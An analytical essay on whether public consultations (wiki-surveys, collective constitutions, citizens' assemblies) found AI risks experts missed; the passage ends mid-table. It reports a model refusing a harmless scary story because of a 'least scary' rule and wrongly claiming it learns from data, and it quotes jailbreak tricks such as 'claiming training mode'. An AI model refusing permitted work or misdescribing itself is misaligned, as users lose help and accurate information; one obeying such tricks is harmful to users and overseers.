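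*RiskLens* (2026) describes two tools that help designers anticipate harms from AI systems. AHA! takes a description of a planned system and generates examples of how it could harm different groups of people. Farsight finds reports of similar incidents while a developer is building a prototype, and suggests possible uses, affected groups and harms, which the developer can edit. If such a tool can produce the same worries as a few hundred survey participants, a company has little reason to run a survey just to add to its list of harms.

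Testing this properly would mean giving lay people, experts and language models the same open question, mixing up their answers, and having judges sort them without knowing who wrote what. Research on related questions doesn't settle this. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), for example, a language model wrote stories about the harms of AI in news media, but the researchers told it which harm to write about.

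A larger study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), suggests that models may offer less variety than people. It compared the estimates of 241 models with those of 1,321 AI researchers.

| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Median estimate | 10% | 5% |
| Range of the middle 90% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

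The newer models' answers were even more alike than the older models' answers. The models gave loss of control over AI as the main cause in 88% of their answers and almost never gave malicious use. A panel of 100 models could therefore resemble the group of identical solvers in Thompson's criticism of the diversity theorem, where extra members add nothing. But similar answers about one probability and its main cause don't prove that models would list the same harms for, say, a hospital's booking system. The study also had no lay participants.

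### How the question changes the answer

Across these surveys, lay people mostly named harms to people who use an AI system or receive its output, such as getting a wrong answer, losing money, failing a course or believing a fake story. They said less about earlier steps, when companies gather data, hire people to label it and decide what to tell customers. They also said little about who would be accountable afterwards.

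People name more varied harms when they are given concrete scenarios. When Li and colleagues asked about generative AI in general, participants who mentioned harms mostly named harms to society that are familiar from the news, such as job losses and the decline of creative and critical thinking. When given a specific situation, participants also mentioned injuries, lawsuits, financial losses and damaged reputations. Their worries differed even between two scenarios about the same failure mode, faulty common sense. People who imagined using Waso to write a trivia quiz thought about wasted time and false beliefs, while those who imagined cooking for a friend with an allergy thought about injury.

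Li and colleagues concluded that the situation mattered more than the failure, because participants tended to name the same risks whether or not they had read what went wrong. Their results support this only for some scenarios. In about ten of the 24, including all five about data, no single answer came from at least a fifth of each group. People who imagined asking Waso for fun places to visit nearby worried about wasting time or getting hurt. Only those who read that Waso had replied with a stranger's name, email address and phone number commonly mentioned the exposure of private information. People who read that Waso had produced racist stereotypes in character descriptions mentioned that risk, but those who hadn't read this seldom did. A realistic situation helps people think through the consequences of a failure, but somebody usually has to tell them about hidden failures first.

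Scenarios also seem to make harms feel more likely. When Jan Tolsdorf and colleagues asked people in 2025 about risks from an expert taxonomy, without stories, people considered most of the risks unlikely. The participants who read about Waso considered most of the failures and consequences likely. Li and colleagues think scenarios may give a more realistic picture of what people believe, which could be true, particularly because many of the scenarios came from real incidents. But a vivid story can also make a rare event seem common, so a scenario that helps people name a danger may make them worse at judging how often it happens.

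Even without a scenario, a small change in a question's wording can make a concern look rare or widespread. When Mun and colleagues asked about harms from misuse or unintended effects, 9.5% of participants mentioned relying too much on AI. When they asked the same people what would be good about never developing the technology, 26.4% said that people would depend less on technology, which is much the same worry. The share of people who name a risk in one survey is therefore an unreliable measure of how many have noticed it.

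## What did alignment assemblies add to the list of risks?

In the surveys described so far, people either wrote down their own worries or scored a list that researchers had drawn up. Alignment assemblies have tried to combine the two methods. The best-known example is the 2023 wiki-survey that the Collective Intelligence Project ran with OpenAI. The Citizens Foundation, the organisation behind the voting website, claims in *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) that the public "did not simply validate an expert agenda; it expanded it".

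### A thousand Americans and 136 statements

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an assembly of 1,000 people who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. Over two weeks in June 2023, they visited All Our Ideas, a wiki-survey website that showed them two statements at a time about what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". They chose the one that mattered more to them, and they could add statements of their own.

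The organisers wrote 92 seed statements about the kinds of harm AI might do, the people it might affect, and ways to measure and reduce the harm. Each statement expressed a single concern, such as that a language model should not pretend to be human. The organisers wanted the results to guide evaluations, which are tests of how an AI model behaves. In a talk that OpenAI hosted a few weeks later, *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), the project's co-director Saffron Huang suggested that a committee of experts could check that the list of risks was complete, and that the public's worries would then help to set priorities. So the organisers didn't rely on the public to find missing risks.

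Moderators screened participants' statements before anyone could vote on them. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant remarks, and statements they could not act on, and they reworded some confusing ones. That left 44 statements from participants, for a total of 136. The moderators removed a statement that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL" because they considered it impossible to act on. The assembly therefore couldn't measure how many people wanted to stop developing AI, although a statement that AI should be regulated like nuclear weapons stayed in and ranked 134th.

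The organisers didn't report how many statements they rejected. In two earlier surveys on the same website, moderators accepted 53% and 43% of participants' ideas (Salganik and Levy, 2012, *Wiki surveys*).

### How the priority score works

The assembly ranked statements by a "priority score" based on how often each one won. On All Our Ideas, a statement with w wins and l losses scores

100 × (w + 1) / [(w + 1) + (l + 1)].

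A statement that has won 20 votes and lost 10 scores 100 × 21/32, or about 66. A new statement starts at 50, and adding 1 to both the wins and the losses stops it from jumping to 0 or 100 after a single vote.

Salganik and Levy, who developed the website's method, point out two weaknesses. Somebody who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of somebody who votes once, and a win over a popular statement counts no more than a win over an unpopular one. In their two surveys, though, the scores correlated at about 0.95 with those from a slower method that corrects for both problems.

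The five highest and five lowest statements in the 2023 assembly were as follows, in shortened form.

| Place | What participants wanted to make sure of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People fully understand AI and don't over-rely on something they don't understand | 67 |
| 2 | There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| 3 | AI can check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and refuse harmful questions | 64 |
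| 4 | People use AI to help and not to hurt | 64 |
| 5 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are open about how it works | 63 |
| 132 | People don't get too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners | 37 |
| 133 | The model doesn't just repeat what its user will agree with | 37 |
| 134 | Governments regulate AI like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| 135 | AI is as free to speak as people are | 33 |
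| 136 | Nobody regulates AI, and it can "run wild" | 20 |

The organisers also sorted the statements into 15 categories and compared the average scores. Oversight, understanding and governance came first, and opposition to heavy regulation came last. They concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. Misuse scored highest of the 11 risk categories, and performance and truthfulness came second. "Advanced AI", which included AI systems taking over or developing survival instincts, came third among the risks and sixth overall. So public concern about AI escaping human control was fairly high even in an exercise about the chatbots of 2023, but experts had been writing about that danger for years.

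### Why did participants' statements win?

Participants wrote only 44 of the 136 statements, yet all of the top five were theirs. If the ranking were random, the probability of this would be

44/136 × 43/135 × 42/134 × 41/133 × 40/132 ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3%. Luck of that kind is a poor explanation.

The 2023 assembly's result is also more striking than the ones that made wiki-surveys popular, because its participants did much better than their share of the statements would predict. In Salganik and Levy's surveys, participants wrote 91% of the ideas for making New York greener and 81% of those for improving education, so a random ranking would have given them about nine and eight of the top ten. They actually contributed eight and seven. *Wiki surveys*, a section of Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes high scores for participants' ideas as a common pattern.

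Their statements may have won because they were broad. Hardly anyone would vote against using AI to help people, and a voter choosing between that and a narrow point about chatbots posing as humans may feel that the first includes the second. Three of the top five also combined several demands, while the organisers had limited each seed statement to one concern. Someone who cared about fact-checking, hate speech or violence could vote for the third statement, but a seed statement on only one of those subjects would appeal to fewer people.

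Wording alone can greatly change a statement's rank. A statement about AI being "used to spread misinformation" ranked 8th, while one about AI being "used for disinformation" ranked 35th. The terms differ in whether the falsehood is deliberate, but voters are unlikely to have considered one problem so much less important than the other.

Participants' statements also probably varied more in quality than the organisers' seed statements, since some people write a slogan that everyone likes and others write something nobody wants. Salganik and Levy found that participants' ideas scored lower on average than the organisers' but varied more, so they appeared at both ends of the ranking. If both groups' scores in 2023 followed a bell curve with an average of 50, but had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5 for seed statements and 10 for participants' statements, the chance of participants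 taking all of the top five places would rise from 0.3% to about 50%.

Scores based on few votes are another possible explanation. A statement that arrived on the last day might have won six votes and lost two, which would give it a score of 70 and put it above the actual winner. The organisers' report doesn't give the number of votes for each statement, but we can estimate it roughly from New York, where people cast about 19 valid votes each. At that rate, 1,000 people would have cast 19,000 votes, and the average statement would have appeared in about 280 contests. Its score would then have a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with about 14 points for a statement with 50 votes.

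All Our Ideas reduces this problem by showing newer pairs of statements more often. In the version that Salganik and Levy describe, a pair with no votes is normally three times as likely to appear as a pair with two. If the 2023 version did the same, luck could easily have changed the order of the top five and might have lifted one or two statements into the top five. Luck probably doesn't explain why all five ranked so high, unless they all arrived very late.

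Even exact scores would measure only how popular the statements were, not whether they were new. Salganik and Levy interviewed people who had run wiki-surveys and found that successful contributions came in two kinds. Some gave the organisers new information. New York's officials, for example, had not listed the idea of plugging ships into the electricity grid so that they needn't run their engines in port. Others put a familiar idea in different words. One proposed banning fracking near the city's reservoirs, which officials would have described as protecting the watershed. The top five statements of 2023 all seem to be of the second kind.

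A risk that only one participant knows about may also be near the bottom of such a ranking. Anyone looking for unlisted risks would do better to read all 44 statements and the rejected ones.

### Over-reliance and the three-part test

The winning statement, the assembly's best-known result, partly meets the first condition of the three-part test. A participant wrote it, but participants could vote on dozens of seed statements before writing their own.

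Over-reliance fails the second condition because it was already a listed risk. In its response to the assembly, OpenAI pointed out that it had already discussed over-reliance in the GPT-4 system card, a document about the model's risks. OpenAI had published the card in March 2023, three months before the assembly, and warned in it that users might overlook the model's mistakes or lose skills. The Collective Intelligence Project also acknowledged that researchers had studied automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions, in earlier technologies.

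Experts may still have underrated over-reliance. OpenAI agreed that the risk needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer explanation. We would need later evidence of harm to judge whether it deserved a higher place on the list.

It is also unclear how highly the public ranked over-reliance. The winning statement began with the need for people to "understand fully what they are and how they work" and mentioned over-reliance only after that, so someone who just wanted clearer information about AI could have voted for it without worrying about that risk. The category for AI's effects on thinking, including critical thinking and creativity, came 12th out of 15, although it contained only three statements.

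The assembly added more detail at an online roundtable, where six participants talked with OpenAI's staff. The group was not random, because the organisers had contacted the first few people who expressed interest and checked that they were serious. One woman who used ChatGPT every day compared it to satellite navigation, which had made people stop memorising routes, and said she could see herself "falling into that same trap" with her own thinking. Another participant worried that governments would rely on AI because it made better decisions, and that people would then lose control of their lives. That danger remains even if the AI is accurate.

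A third participant learned at the roundtable that he couldn't teach a chatbot directly by talking to it, because its makers don't normally update the model during a conversation. This misunderstanding can lead to over-reliance, because a user who thinks the chatbot has learned from a correction may trust it more the next time, when it is just as likely to make the same mistake. The organisers recommended that companies explain such things in plain language inside their products.

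OpenAI attended the roundtable, considered the findings and responded to them, as it had agreed to do. But its response mostly listed work already under way, such as grants for experiments in public input and a network of outside testers. OpenAI promised to support research in line with the recommendations but did not commit to a particular test for over-reliance. At the July talk, Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at OpenAI, had said that the company wanted to act on public input slowly because changes to its models could have unintended effects on many people. The assembly gave OpenAI another reason to work on a risk it already knew about, but there is no clear evidence that the assembly changed what the company did.

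### Two concerns near the bottom

The assembly also shows how a public vote can push a risk down the list. Attachment to chatbots as friends or romantic partners ranked 132nd of 136, just above models that repeat what their users will agree with. Anyone using the ranking to decide which risks to ignore would have dismissed these two among the first, though both later received much more attention.

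The low score for agreeable chatbots may be due to a missing word, however. The statement in the organisers' list lacks the word "not", so supporting it meant supporting a model that "does just repeat what the person using it will agree with". If participants saw the same wording, those who disliked flattery would have voted against it. The statement about attachment has no such problem, but its low score doesn't prove that people thought attachment was harmless. Voters had to choose between statements and may have considered it a real danger but less urgent than misinformation or weak regulation.

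### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has since moved from American to international samples. Its Global Dialogues are online surveys about AI in which participants answer some questions in their own words. They are separate from the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is a meeting of governments. That meeting held its first session in Geneva in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

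Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, give details of seven rounds. Each had between 971 and 1,280 participants from roughly 55 to 65 countries, for a total of 7,522 responses. To measure how closely the participants resembled the world's population, Hadfield and Konya used the formula

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is a group's share of the sample and qᵢ is its share of the world's population. A score of 1 means a perfect match. When they divided people by country, gender and age, the average score was 0.34, so about two-thirds of the sample would have had to come from different groups to match the world. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 could reach only about 0.79, because there are more than 2,000 such groups.

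If analysts weight the answers to correct for this, an average round is only as informative as a random sample of 189 people. When they weight by country and by urban or rural residence, the figure falls to about 96, because few rural people took part. Weighting can't recover the views of groups with nobody in the sample. An online survey is unlikely to reach a farmer who never goes online, even though that farmer may depend on software that decides who gets a loan.

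Some participants raised concerns missing from the main American lists. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2024*, an annual review, quotes answers from a pilot with 1,200 people in 68 countries. One participant, who described their culture as collectivist, feared that AI would "lead to a more individualistic world". Neither Pew's seven concerns nor the 15 categories of 2023 have a heading for this, though researchers had long discussed the danger that AI would spread one culture's values. Another participant worried that a government with full control of AI would suppress the public's rights, whereas the Americans, in their top statements, treated regulation as protection. Experts had not missed this risk, since the specialists in the Delphi study ranked power centralisation among the most severe.

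Most of the published results are closed ratings, meaning answers to questions the organisers wrote. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which summarises the 2025 results, reports that 87.4% of participants feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, and 73.1% wanted adults to discourage such attachment. The apparent reversal of the 2023 ranking may reflect differences in what was asked and who answered, because the new question was about children, the participants came from many countries, and they could express concern about attachment without giving up anything else.

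The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* suggests that the public can make distinctions about relationships with AI that regulators miss. Participants did distinguish between age groups, but the organisers had already drawn that distinction by asking separately about children and older people. Only 12.6% of participants thought that the risks of AI companionship generally outweighed the benefits for a lonely older person, and nearly a third said that it depended on the individual. This is useful for anyone designing rules, since a ban that protects teenagers might harm older people.

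The same article reports that agreement on one question about AI's effect on personal relationships ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. The project treats such variation as proof that a single set of global rules will fail. But in a sample of 1,000 that mirrored the world's population, only about 10 people would come from Central Asia and about 22 from Central America. The cultural difference may be real, but with so few people, chance could account for much of the gap.

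The sixth round dealt with AI agents, which can book travel or transfer money for their users. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten participants preferred an agent that asks permission in high-stakes situations, even if it is slower. Among people who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a human to step in when it made a mistake, and three-quarters thought automatic refunds for costly errors were very important. Lists of AI risks rarely cover refunds because they describe harms and not what should happen afterwards, so the participants' answers are more useful for designing remedies than for extending the lists.

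The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that Meta and the British and American AI safety institutes, among others, used the Dialogues to test assumptions and decide what to evaluate, but it doesn't identify a risk that any of them added as a result. It also describes a different project that came closer to finding a failure, working with Factum and other local organisations before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections to ask chatbots practical questions about voting. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question included local details. Recognising those answers as useless took knowledge of Sri Lankan elections that most people in a random international sample would have lacked.

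### Taiwan's assembly on information integrity

Taiwan's alignment assemblies were more closely connected to government. In 2023, its digital ministry and the Collective Intelligence Project ran a pilot on generative AI that covered copyright, payment for people's work, bias and public services. In March 2024, the ministry held a national assembly on information integrity, including how to respond to AI-generated scams. The ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 people from those who volunteered. They met online in small groups, so unlike the Americans who voted on All Our Ideas, they could question one another's reasons.

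Participants supported requiring online platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements, and in July 2024 Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that included such a requirement. The ministry had chosen the subject because scammers were already cheating people with fake advertisements that used celebrities' faces, so the assembly could not have discovered that risk. If the scams had continued because nobody made the platforms act, they were a neglected risk, and the assembly contributed by showing politicians that the public would support a remedy.

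## What did the public add when it wrote rules for AI models?

Some public processes ask people for rules instead of risks. A rule can still reveal a risk, because the person proposing it usually has a failure in mind. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to admit its flaws presumably expects it to hide them. But we can't always infer a risk from a rule. Someone who wants a chatbot to be creative may only be expressing a taste, and someone who says it shouldn't be scary could be thinking of horror stories or of a machine that threatens people.

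*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented example, the collective constitution that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project produced in 2023. Anthropic had already written a constitution for its Claude models, so the public's rules can be compared with a developer's. Huang, Liao and their colleagues all worked for one of the two organisations, so they were judging their own project, but they published the votes and both constitutions.

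### A thousand people and 275 statements

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to say they had discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. The organisers added this screen because pilots without it attracted more spam, even after they tried other ways of explaining the subject. They assumed the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023.

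But many people who have heard of ChatGPT have never discussed it with anyone. The screen probably removed most people who knew little about chatbots, including some affected by other kinds of AI, such as people whose benefits a computer program had stopped. They might have had little to say about how a chatbot should behave, but they were also the least likely to repeat what they had read in the news.

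Participants voted on Polis, an open-source wiki-survey website. Unlike All Our Ideas, the website used for the 2023 risk assembly, Polis shows one statement at a time, and people choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure". The organisers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them adapted from Anthropic's constitution. They did this because people in pilots without seed statements had been confused and had suggested things outside the project's scope. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

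Moderators cut the list to 275 statements, using much the same criteria as in the risk assembly. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. This rule implies a specific failure, in which an AI learns of a crime and tells nobody. The moderators' reason made sense for a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent that can send emails could report a crime, so its developers have to decide whether it should.

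### How consensus scoring works

Polis looks for groups of people who vote alike. The software places each participant on a two-dimensional map, with similar voters close together, and then divides the map into clusters. In this case it found two, one with about 65% of the participants and the other with about 35%. Each statement s then receives a score for "group-aware consensus", which is the estimated probability that a random member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group:

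GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s).

The organisers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. That put the cut-off score at 0.723. The invented examples below show how the score works.

| Statement | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly popular | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Included |
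| Popular, but divisive | 100% | 70% | 0.70 | Dropped |
| Unfamiliar: a quarter agree and the rest are unsure | 25% | 25% | 0.06 | Dropped |

The divisive statement has more support overall than the popular one (nearly 90% against 86%), but it fails because many people in the smaller group don't support it. Huang and colleagues chose this measure to protect smaller groups from a "tyranny of the majority", but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Both descriptions are partly right, because the score protects a third of the participants if they vote as a bloc, but not a few scattered people who know something the others don't.

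Unfamiliar statements matter most for finding missed risks. Nobody opposes them, but an "unsure" vote lowers a statement's score exactly as much as a vote against it. A danger that only nurses have met will therefore rank low here, just as it would in an assembly's final vote. Huang and colleagues did not analyse which statements received many "unsure" votes, but the data are public, so someone else could. Those statements would be a good place to look for unlisted risks.

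The organisers chose the cut-off to make the public's document about as long as Anthropic's constitution, because they thought training was more likely to succeed with a document of similar size. The cut-off did not depend on whether a statement described a danger. The median statement scored 0.70, so more than half of the 275 fell below the cut-off. Huang and colleagues give six examples of the dropped statements, including that AI should have emotions, that it should be an ordained minister, and two opposing statements about whether the common good or individual liberty should come first. None of the six describes an overlooked danger, but they are a small sample of the well over a hundred statements dropped.

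### Merging and rewording

The organisers next merged similar statements, so that an idea wouldn't count for more in training just because several people had submitted it. Three people did this independently and then settled their differences. Most of the mergers look harmless, but a few lost an important distinction. "AI should be law-abiding" and "The AI should never override the law" became a single rule that AI should be law-abiding. A chatbot that helps a user cheat on taxes isn't law-abiding, but an AI would need power over courts or officials to override the law, which is a different and much larger danger.

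Finally, the organisers rewrote each rule to begin with words such as "Choose the response that", because Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, needs instructions in that form. A model writes two responses to the same prompt, an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution, and developers use many such choices to train the model. A principle can therefore influence only what a chatbot writes, not whether a company collects personal data or replaces its staff. The instructions had asked participants for rules for a chatbot's behaviour, so those with wider worries had little reason to mention them.

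### What only the public's constitution contained

The finished public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's. Nine of the 75 closely match seed statements, in whole or in part, so participants supplied most of the rest. Huang and colleagues labeled each principle in both documents with one or two words, compared the labels, and found that roughly half of the concepts overlapped.

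*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) points out that roughly half of the public's principles did not match Anthropic's. But a principle that Anthropic lacked is not necessarily about a danger. Some of the public's principles only name virtues, such as being "most creative" or "more convenient". The public's document focused more than Anthropic's on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and more than half of the public's principles encouraged good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour.

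Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) contains both the public's constitution and Anthropic's own. Four of the public's principles have no close counterpart in Anthropic's and each imply a fairly clear way a model could fail.

| What the public wanted from the model | Failure it implies | Had experts described it by mid-2023? |
|---|---|---|
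| Not to fall for tricks such as "claiming training mode or pretending that rules don't count" | Users talk the model out of its safety rules | Yes, as "jailbreaks" |
| To be "accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities" | The model works badly for disabled people | Yes, as poorer performance for some social groups |
| To "promote good mental health" | Conversations leave users feeling worse | Partly, mainly as encouragement of self-harm |
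| Not to dismiss "the human process of creativity, credibility, and learning" | People stop using or valuing their own abilities | Yes, as the loss of skills through over-reliance |

OpenAI's GPT-4 system card of March 2023 had covered jailbreaks, self-harm and the loss of skills. A 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues had included worse performance for some groups. It is therefore doubtful that any of the four concerns meets the second condition of the three-part test, although the card's warnings about self-harm are narrower than a concern for mental health in general.

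The rule about tricks is the most specific of the 75. It reads as if its author had seen or tried a jailbreak on a chatbot. That fits the argument from local knowledge, but developers had been watching jailbreaks too. The rule about disability adds more, because Anthropic's constitution opposed discrimination in several places without mentioning disability. A chatbot that treats all its users alike can still be hard to use for somebody who relies on a screen reader.

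A gap in Anthropic's constitution is also only weak evidence that the company's staff missed a risk. They wrote the document to train a model, not to list every danger, and a company can deal with jailbreaks in other ways.

The public's constitution had gaps too. It has no equivalent of Anthropic's rule against giving the impression of medical, legal or financial authority, although participants could have adopted a seed statement that AI should not act as if it were giving official professional advice. It also left out a seed statement about respecting non-Western perspectives, a subject covered by four of Anthropic's principles. An all-American sample may have found that subject less pressing.

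Anthropic also had a principle against the model trying to build a relationship with the user. The public's closest rule was that the model shouldn't lead a person on. Attachment to chatbots also ranked near the bottom in the 2023 risk assembly.

### How the trained model behaved

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the training data and the number of steps.

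| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. A lead of 22 points is small and means raters would prefer that model in about 1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) = 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant. They treat the score as harmlessness in the text but label it "harmfulness" in the table, which would reverse the result.

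The clearest difference was on BBQ, a test of social bias that measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a text doesn't give enough information to answer a question. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the rule on accessibility may explain a comparatively large improvement on disability. The public's many rules about objectivity could also explain it, since a model that tries to be objective should more often reply that it can't tell. With only one model for each constitution, nobody can separate these causes. Several of Anthropic's principles already mentioned racism or sexism, but the result suggests that the company might have given impartiality too little weight.

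Some of the public's rules had unintended effects. One favoured the "least scary" response, and the model trained on the public's rules declined when a researcher requested a scary story about death. Another favoured responses that showed learning from mistakes. When a researcher asked the same model whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and said it became smarter as it saw more data. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution answered that it couldn't improve over time. The rule about learning sounds sensible, but it had encouraged a common misunderstanding of chatbots, which a participant in OpenAI's 2023 roundtable already held when he arrived.

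### Ranking responses for OpenAI

Huang and colleagues suggested showing future participants examples of a model's behaviour so they could connect abstract principles to results. OpenAI later built a survey around such examples.

OpenAI's work on public input began in May 2023, when it offered ten $100,000 grants for "Democratic Inputs to AI", experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow. The grants funded methods of consulting people more than efforts to list risks. In January 2024, OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to continue the work. The team came to focus on the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) accompanied a February 2025 update that drew partly on pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

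OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a fuller attempt, with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts whose best answer might be a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own.

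OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses by following the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the Spec matched public opinion, because OpenAI had trained the model on data about human preferences, and the model could have relied on that training where the Spec was vague. The disagreements were mostly about the limits of speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

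Two secondary accounts, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe what OpenAI did about three of these disagreements.

| What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content | Adopted: models may write it for a broad audience, even about a particular politician or party, but not to manipulate people | It clarified an existing rule |
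| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, though OpenAI agreed in principle | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

In both cases that OpenAI didn't adopt, the public wanted to relax a restriction and the company pointed out the danger. People who defend public input as a way to find missed risks would expect the opposite. The task partly explains this, because participants ranked four responses to one prompt. A single tailored political message looks harmless, and ranking responses that way can't reveal the danger of sending millions of them. OpenAI acknowledged that participants had judged each case in isolation, without considering, for example, how erotica might affect children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot.

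One case does point towards a safety concern that the participants cared about. OpenAI had a researcher read their answers and write proposed changes, and separately had a reasoning model do the whole job. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. Experts on suicide already know that people often hint at their intentions, so the risk was not new. But the example shows that a subtle concern can be lost when software summarises a thousand people's answers. OpenAI also didn't check with the participants that its final proposals reflected what they had meant.

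### Public input since then

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 update to the Model Spec included several improvements that came from this exercise. The notes don't mention public input for the updates of October 2025, December 2025 or August 2026. The October update added guidance on delusions, isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback among the usual reasons for changing the document, along with problems that staff notice, new safety policies and new products. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version.

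In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its short list of principles with *Claude's Constitution*, a 79-page document that explains its reasoning to the model. Abiri complains that the new document never mentions the 2023 experiment and uses none of its lessons. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), who wrote the constitution, thank external reviewers. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that these reviewers included specialists in law, psychology and philosophy.

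Anthropic has since consulted more widely, though still by invitation. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which Anthropic hopes might inform the constitution. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, the discussion kept returning to how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved much less often in several internal tests, though Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing. The idea for this remedy came from scholars drawing on years of specialist study.

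The company also heard from a far larger group of non-specialists in a study published in March 2026. Nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they used AI, what they hoped for from it and what they feared. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says that the team responsible for such research uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour and design new tests. A random sample of that size would almost certainly include somebody with an experience that only one person in 10,000 has had. But the participants were volunteers who already used Claude, so the study could not reach people who avoid chatbots or who know AI only through decisions that others use it to make about them.

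## What have citizens' assemblies and juries on AI added?

Most people who took part in OpenAI's and Anthropic's projects voted or wrote on their own. Members of citizens' assemblies and juries, by contrast, spend days learning about AI, questioning specialists and arguing with one another. If the argument from diversity is right, and original points appear only when people build on each other's remarks, these groups should raise concerns that surveys don't.

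### Forty people in French-speaking Switzerland

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one of the most recent assemblies. EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that specialises in such events, designed and led the discussions. The organisers sent a survey about AI to 7,000 random addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office, and 734 people completed it. Of these, 177 were willing to give up two weekends, and the organisers chose 40 of them in a draw weighted by age, sex, education and political views.

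The weighting corrected for the common tendency of people with a university-level education to volunteer more often. They made up about 49% of the volunteers, compared with 44% of everyone who answered the survey and 38% of the final 40. But nine in ten people never returned the survey, and the organisers thought that some of them may have felt they knew too little about AI.

The assembly met for four days in November 2025, and its members were free to decide which issues mattered and what to propose. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of parliament spoke about regulation, data security and digital sovereignty (how far a country controls its own technology). On the second day, Salathé and Olga Baranova of CH++, an association that promotes technological know-how in Swiss politics, talked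 about the transition to AI. Members then sorted their concerns into eight clusters, narrowed these to five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs, and a label to certify that a human made a work.

The table sets the survey's six concerns, and three that it didn't ask about, beside what the assembly did with them.

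| Concern | Very or extremely concerned, in the survey | Assembly's response |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as hacking | 81% | A federal task force on cybercrime |
| Telling real information from AI content | 77% | Labels that prove human authorship |
| Loss of privacy | 65% | Data protection courses, and independent audits of AI users and providers |
| AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | A general call to limit AI's autonomous decisions, but no proposal |
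| Job losses | 59% | Four proposals, mostly on retraining and financial support |
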